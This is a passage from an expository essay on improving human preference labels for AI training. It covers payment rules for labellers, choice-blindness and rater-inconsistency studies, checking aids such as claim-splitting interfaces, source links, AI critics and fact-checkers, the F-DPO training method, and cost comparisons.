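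Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that gives workers the right incentive and pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers are all wrong. The proof assumes that workers try to maximise their average pay, but the two researchers also extend the result to workers who value money differently. In preliminary experiments on Mechanical Turk, with more than 900 worker-task pairs, error rates often fell by half or more at no extra cost.

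The rule rewards labellers for acting on the confidence they have, but it may not be enough to make them check. Suppose the three items are hidden among 20 pairs, each costing $1.50 to check. A labeller who checks everything and is right 95% of the time expects a bonus of $10 × 0.95³, or $8.57. Marking everything "not sure" earns $5.12 without any work. The difference is $3.45, far less than the $30 cost of checking all 20 pairs. The maximum bonus would have to be about $87 to cover that cost.

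Shah, Zhou and Peres (*Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, 2015) developed a similar rule that lets workers tick every option they think might be right. If one worker can't decide whether a photograph shows a cheetah or a leopard, and another can't decide between a cheetah and a jaguar, their combined answers point to a cheetah. The researchers prove that no payment rule can make workers tick every option they think has any chance of being right, and no others, so they assume that people don't hold very small doubts. When workers compare only two answers, ticking both gives the company no more information than "not sure" does.

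### Labellers who are confident and wrong

Shah and Zhou define confidence as the worker's own estimate of the chance of being right. A labeller who is 95% sure that the invented paracetamol trial is real should therefore mark the false answer under Shah and Zhou's rule. If the pair is a known-answer item, the labeller loses the whole bonus but had no reason to expect that when choosing.

Even labellers who know their average accuracy may have no reason to skip conflict pairs. In the earlier bonus example, unchecked labels were right 83% of the time overall but only 20% on conflict pairs. Labellers who can't tell which pairs are in conflict should be 83% confident in every label, which is above an 80% threshold. A 90% threshold would make them either check or mark "not sure", but a labeller who believes their unchecked labels are right 93% of the time would still answer everything.

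The quiz experiment suggests how persuasive text can distort confidence. People who took the quiz alone were 66.5% confident in their answers on average, while those who chatted with Claude were 78.9% confident. Because Claude argued for the right answer about half the time, the people who chatted with it were right on about 69% of questions overall, much the same as people on their own. If the confidence threshold for answering were 75%, a person with the first group's average confidence would skip a question, and one with the second group's would answer it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues found that more confident answers were still more likely to be right, so confidence was still of some use.

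A "not sure" option can therefore improve the labels on a conflict pair or make them worse. Suppose 100 labellers see the paracetamol pair and, as in the earlier example, the accurate answer gets 48 labels: 36 from the 40 people who check and 12 from the 60 who don't. If half of those who didn't check on each side mark "not sure", the accurate answer's share rises to 42 out of 70, or 60%. But the confident tone may make everyone who chose the polished answer feel certain. If only the 12 who chose the accurate answer without checking mark "not sure", its share falls to 36 out of 88, or 41%.

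A company may be able to correct labellers' overconfidence by showing them their past mistakes, or it can give them tools that make errors easier to find. Neither helps if labellers know which answer is false and prefer it anyway.

### Labels with no settled view behind them

The labellers discussed so far each had a belief or a preference, even if it was wrong. Others may have neither until they have to choose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, looked for signs of this using choice blindness, a method psychologists first used with photographs of faces. An experimenter secretly swaps the option a person chose for the one they rejected, then asks the person to explain their choice.

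Wu's 50 participants, recruited through Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. After some of the comparisons, they saw one answer on a new page under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. Four times per participant, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants pointed this out in only 18 of 200 cases, or 9%.

One participant had chosen an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised that answer for providing "specific and accurate information".

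Participants who didn't object to a swap may still have had a preference. In 34.5% of cases, they gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen. In 21%, the reasons fitted the swapped answer, and in 35.5% they were too vague to match to either. Some participants may have noticed a swap but said nothing. Nine objected to none of the swaps but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also showed only one answer, so participants had to remember the other. Wu didn't show them the same pairs again later, which would have been a better test of whether their choices were stable.

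Unstable labels may do the most harm when the two answers are close. In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on real preference data after reversing 30% of the labels. The models still learned most of what the original labels contained when the reversed labels came from the pairs with the largest differences in score, but they learned almost nothing when the reversed labels came from the pairs with the smallest differences.

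Ghafouri and colleagues found more direct evidence of instability in people who rated the same thing more than once. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains all such cases, because people who passed attention checks also gave inconsistent ratings. If they are right, paying people to be more attentive would not remove all of the instability.

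Their finding that 18.6% of majority verdicts on harmfulness changed may overstate the effect of leaving out inconsistent raters. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with using all raters, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to combine both counts, in which case leaving out the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. The more consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so some verdicts may have changed because the remaining raters were stricter, not because their views were more genuine.

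### What a payment could elicit

A bonus gives labellers who don't know the answer to a factual question a reason to look it up. But if the question is which of two replies sounds friendlier, the company has no correct label to reward. Shah and Zhou's rule can't help, because it requires questions with known answers.

The company could instead pay for agreement or consistency. As on questions of fact, however, labellers could earn those payments by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the shorter reply. Paying for time and written reasons might lead them to think harder and form a more stable preference, but the task would have partly created that preference. Wu's participants could also write reasons for choices they hadn't made.

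A company could instead let labellers report that they have no preference, and pay them the same as for any other label. They would then lose no money by admitting it, although some might use the option to avoid reading the answers. Including a few pairs in which one answer is plainly rude would help to identify labellers who do this.

Repeating pairs can also show where labellers' views are unstable, provided their pay doesn't depend on the result. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. If many people change their minds about the same pair, the company can give that pair less weight in training or ask a clearer question.

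## Making answers easier to check

A labeller in the bonus example has a reason to check when rB(a - u) ≥ c, so a company doesn't have to rely on the bonus, B, alone. It can lower c, the cost of a check, by helping labellers find the relevant facts sooner. If the six-minute search for the paracetamol dose took two minutes, the smallest sufficient bonus would fall from $250 to about $83. The company can also raise a, the accuracy of labellers who check.

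An assistant that displays a verdict can also raise u, the accuracy of labellers who don't check, because they can copy the verdict. If copying makes them right 90% of the time instead of 83%, a two-minute check adds only 5 percentage points, and the smallest bonus that gets them to check is $200. The labels improve, but the company has to pay almost as much as before to get anyone to look for the assistant's mistakes.

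### Splitting answers into claims

Long answers are hard to compare because each paragraph mixes several claims. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short statements with one piece of information each, keeping the original wording where possible. The interface shows statements less relevant to the question in paler grey, and connects similar statements in the two answers with lines labelled by keyword. For the paracetamol pair, a line labelled "dose" might connect 4 grams with 6 grams, showing the labeller where the answers disagree.

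The researchers tested the interface on 160 native English speakers from Prolific, who received £6 for about half an hour. Each person made five comparisons with the interface and five with ordinary side-by-side text. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3% with the interface. Each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer, which costs about 6p at that rate of pay. Among the 138 participants who expressed some uncertainty, accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points.

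The study measured "accuracy" as agreement with a dataset in which Anthropic's crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer. Those workers may have chosen some well-written but false answers. Shi and colleagues also removed questions that required specialist knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal, so the paracetamol question would probably have been removed too. The study therefore shows that the interface helps people agree with earlier labellers on easy topics, but not that it helps them find false statements.

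A labeller who sees the two doses side by side still has to look up the right one. The grey text could even hide a problem, because a statement that matters little to the question may still need checking. The claim about the invented 2019 trial doesn't include a dose, so the interface might print it faintly. One participant warned that users may "not read the text as a whole".

Another approach is to ask people about parts of a problem before they see any AI answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 questions about which an AI model was unsure. Seeing the model's two candidate answers made people much more accurate where the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate where it was wrong. People who instead answered sub-questions, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this imbalance. A company could likewise ask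 labellers for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol before showing them answers A and B, so that they look it up without having read B's confident prose.

### Showing sources and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested whether explanations and links to sources help people notice wrong answers. They recruited 308 adults in the United States through Prolific and gave each one eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time, and then gave their own. Some of Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves. Everyone received $3.75, however well they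 did.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 82 seconds |

Without explanations or sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to everyday questions, but more relevant to conflict pairs.

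Explanations made participants more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time and agreed with Theta the other 63%. Those who had links but didn't open any were correct 24.2% of the time. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more often.

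The links led to real pages that were relevant and mostly accurate. Answer B's citation leads nowhere, and a labeller who doesn't click it won't find that out. Several participants wrote that they found an answer more credible just because it had sources, so links can act as a surface cue too. A company could have software check that each reference exists before a labeller sees the pair. That might expose the invented trial without extra work for the labeller, but it wouldn't catch an answer that misreports a real trial.

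Contradictions in explanations also helped participants reject wrong answers. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance on particular questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for readers, but this can't help with answer B, which is false and consistent.

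### AI critics

A critic is a language model that points out possible errors in an answer. William Saunders and colleagues trained such models in 2022. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a stronger critic that OpenAI developed for code. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and reinforcement learning made the critic more likely to write the kind they rated highly.

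CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did on their own. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than those without help, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT produced alone. They often deleted its comments but less often added new ones.

McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a labeller had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second labeller gave a "flawless" answer a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had already reported a problem.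 Some reviewers may also have believed problems the critic had invented.

Google DeepMind has since tested AI help on a task closer to the paracetamol question. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Bard had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for workers from Prolific, who could search the web themselves.

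The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, of which it got only 60.5% right. Separate groups of workers, averaging about 72 people each, saw different parts of the AI's output.

| What workers saw | Accuracy | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
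| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. Workers who saw only the evidence did better overall than those without help, and no worse where the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped workers more where it was right, but led them to accept many of its mistakes. Accuracy in those cases was below 50%, so collecting more votes wouldn't correct the mistakes. McAleese and colleagues similarly warn that critics may introduce consistent new biases into labels.

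Jain and colleagues also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the 280 sentences from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. When workers had search results and quotations, accuracy was 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. The bonus made workers spend longer on each sentence. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, it also raised unassisted accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was just statistically significant. Workers offered the bonus still relied too much on the AI's verdicts. The sentences were so hard that many workers may have been unable to reach 80%, which would have weakened the incentive.

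Once workers had more practice, showing them search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. In a later round with the same pool of people, accuracy without help had risen to 74.1% on the 280 sentences. Workers who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence along with the evidence were right only 70.0% of the time.

Other experiments have found that people accept AI mistakes even when their job is to check the AI's work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They often recognised an error without changing their own rating. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected tables of emissions data that an AI system had filled in, and those who liked AI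 more left more of its errors in place.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gave some of its 410 annotators AI suggestions on subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't speed them up, but they made annotators more confident and moved their labels towards the model's.

Having two AI systems argue opposite sides may reduce deference. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, then had them read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy made three short arguments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single copy argued for one answer and replied to questions, and accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

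The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is close to chance. The researchers had also arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, which left a lot of room for improvement. Jain and colleagues tried a simpler version, showing workers one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Those workers were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than workers without help. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

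### Taking truth out of the preference label

A company could also ask ordinary labellers only which answer they prefer, and have someone else, or an automatic system, record whether each answer is true. The labeller comparing the paracetamol answers would then not need to look up the dose.

The company would still have to get the fact-checkers to check, but it could ask them to submit their evidence. Jain and colleagues did this when they paid people to write examples for training their AI fact-checker. The software accepted a submission only if every explanation cited evidence and every quotation matched the text in the search results. A fact-checker could still choose a poor source, but couldn't just guess.

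Expert labellers are the most obvious source of better verdicts. A pharmacist may know that 6 grams is too much without looking it up, which raises u as well as a. But experience doesn't guarantee that someone will find an error. The contractors whom McAleese and colleagues compared with CriticGPT reported a median of five years' Python programming experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, yet they missed many of the inserted bugs. The researchers attribute this mainly to how brief the contractors' reviews were, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar software libraries, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs.

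Automatic fact-checking is cheaper, and Jain and colleagues' system was more accurate than their unassisted workers. Combining the two worked best, with the AI deciding the sentences it was confident about and people judging the other 280 by majority vote. This raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when people saw the AI's search results and quotations. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly found that preference labels produced by AI systems under human guidance matched a verified set more often than labels from people or AI alone, especially on objective tasks.

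A company with separate verdicts must decide what to do when they conflict with preferences. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose F-DPO, a version of DPO, which trains a model directly on labelled pairs. F-DPO marks each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, it reverses the preference. If both answers have the same mark, it keeps the original preference.

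F-DPO also makes training push harder on pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer. For each pair, training tries to reduce

-log σ(β(m - λd)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)). Here m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and β is a scaling constant. The value of d is 1 if the chosen answer is factual and the other hallucinated, and 0 otherwise. The researchers usually set λ (lambda), the size of the extra penalty, to 100.

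In ordinary DPO, a pair's push on the model weakens as the model learns that pair. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the push falls to about 12% of its maximum when m reaches 20. With the penalty, it is still above 99.9% at that point, so the model keeps learning from differences in truth long after it would have stopped learning from differences in style.

Chaduvula and colleagues built a training set of 45,000 pairs by combining an existing preference dataset with answers into which a language model had inserted errors. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, marked the answers for factual accuracy. It also scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted any answer below 5 as hallucinated.

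| Model | Hallucinated answers before training | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven, though it left Gemma-2-2B slightly worse than before training. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping pairs alone reduced the hallucination rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, the extra penalty alone reduced it to 3.2%, and using both reduced it to 0.8%.

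GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the answers, which weakens these results because a model trained on its labels may learn to satisfy its particular standards. In a sample checked against human judgements, its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with them. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions with its own correct answers. The model's accuracy when choosing a single answer was 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. On AlpacaEval, another set of general questions, the differences were mostly small, and Qwen3-8B hallucinated more after F-DPO (3.0%) than before training (1.7%).

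A yes-or-no mark also loses information. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to mark an answer as hallucinated if it had any fault, even vagueness or a missing fact. If answer A gave the right dose but misstated a detail about cold remedies, both paracetamol answers would count as hallucinated, and F-DPO would keep a labeller's preference for the dangerous answer.

Even imperfect verdicts could help considerably on conflict pairs. Suppose an automatic check judges each answer correctly 88% of the time, independently of the other, and labellers choose the accurate answer 48% of the time, as in the earlier example. The check gets both answers right on 77% of pairs, and F-DPO then records the accurate answer as preferred. The check gives both answers the same mark on 21% of pairs, and F-DPO keeps the labellers' choice. It gets both wrong on the remaining 1%, and F-DPO records the false answer as preferred.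 About 88% of the final labels therefore favour the accurate answer. But a mistaken verdict affects every label on its pair, so hiring more labellers for that pair wouldn't correct it.

### What the alternatives cost

We can use the bonus example to estimate roughly what these options cost. As before, one pair in ten is a conflict pair, ordinary labellers earn $15 an hour, or $0.25 per comparison, the company audits a random 5% of labels, and a six-minute check makes labellers right 95% of the time on both kinds of pair. The assistant cuts the check to two minutes, and its running costs are small enough to ignore.

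The company pays the expert $100 an hour, which is within the range of advertised medical rates, offers no bonus, and trusts them to do the work. The expert needs one minute to read a pair and is right on 95% of ordinary pairs and 80% of conflict pairs from knowledge alone. A six-minute check raises both figures to 98%. All the accuracy figures are invented.

| Option | Smallest bonus | Average cost per pair | Accuracy, conflict pairs | Accuracy, all pairs |
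|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller doesn't check | None | $0.25 | 20% | 83% |
| Larger bonus for an unassisted check | $250 | $12.13 | 95% | 95% |
| Bonus for an assisted check | $83 | $4.21 | 95% | 95% |
| Bonus for an assisted check, with some deference to the AI | $143 | $6.68 | 45% | 90% |
| Expert relies on knowledge | None | $1.67 | 80% | 93.5% |
| Expert checks | None | $11.67 | 98% | 98% |

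Assistance cuts the cost by about two-thirds if it makes checking faster but no less accurate. If labellers accept too many of the assistant's mistakes, the company pays more and labellers still choose the false answer in most conflict pairs. If the company used sentinel pairs for 5% of the work instead of random audits, an accurate assistant would cut the smallest bonus from $40 to about $13.

The two-minute figure is the most doubtful assumption. Shi et al., Kim et al., and Jain et al. all found that their tools made people slower. But some people without tools may have checked little, so these experiments don't show how much time a tool saves someone who would have searched anyway. Six minutes may also be too short for a long answer. In Jain et al.'s first round, workers without help rated about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes.

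Paying an expert who already knows the dose costs less than any of the bonuses for random audits in the table. Reading the pair would cost $0.62 at $37 an hour, the lowest of the medical rates mentioned earlier, and $3 at $180 an hour. The saving depends on sending each question to someone who knows the subject. A pharmacist judging a claim about tax law may do no better than an ordinary labeller and costs several times as much.

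Separating fact-checking from preference judgments lets several labellers share one check. If five labellers compare a pair of answers for $0.25 each and one expert checks the facts, the pair costs $12.92, or $2.58 per label. Paying all five labellers enough to check the facts themselves would cost about $61. If an automatic system settled 85% of pairs and passed the rest to the expert, the average cost would fall to $3 per pair, or $0.60 per label.

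The automatic system's confident mistakes would then go unnoticed. In Jain and colleagues' data, the AI was wrong on about 8% of the sentences it was confident about. Even if experts had judged the other 280 sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.
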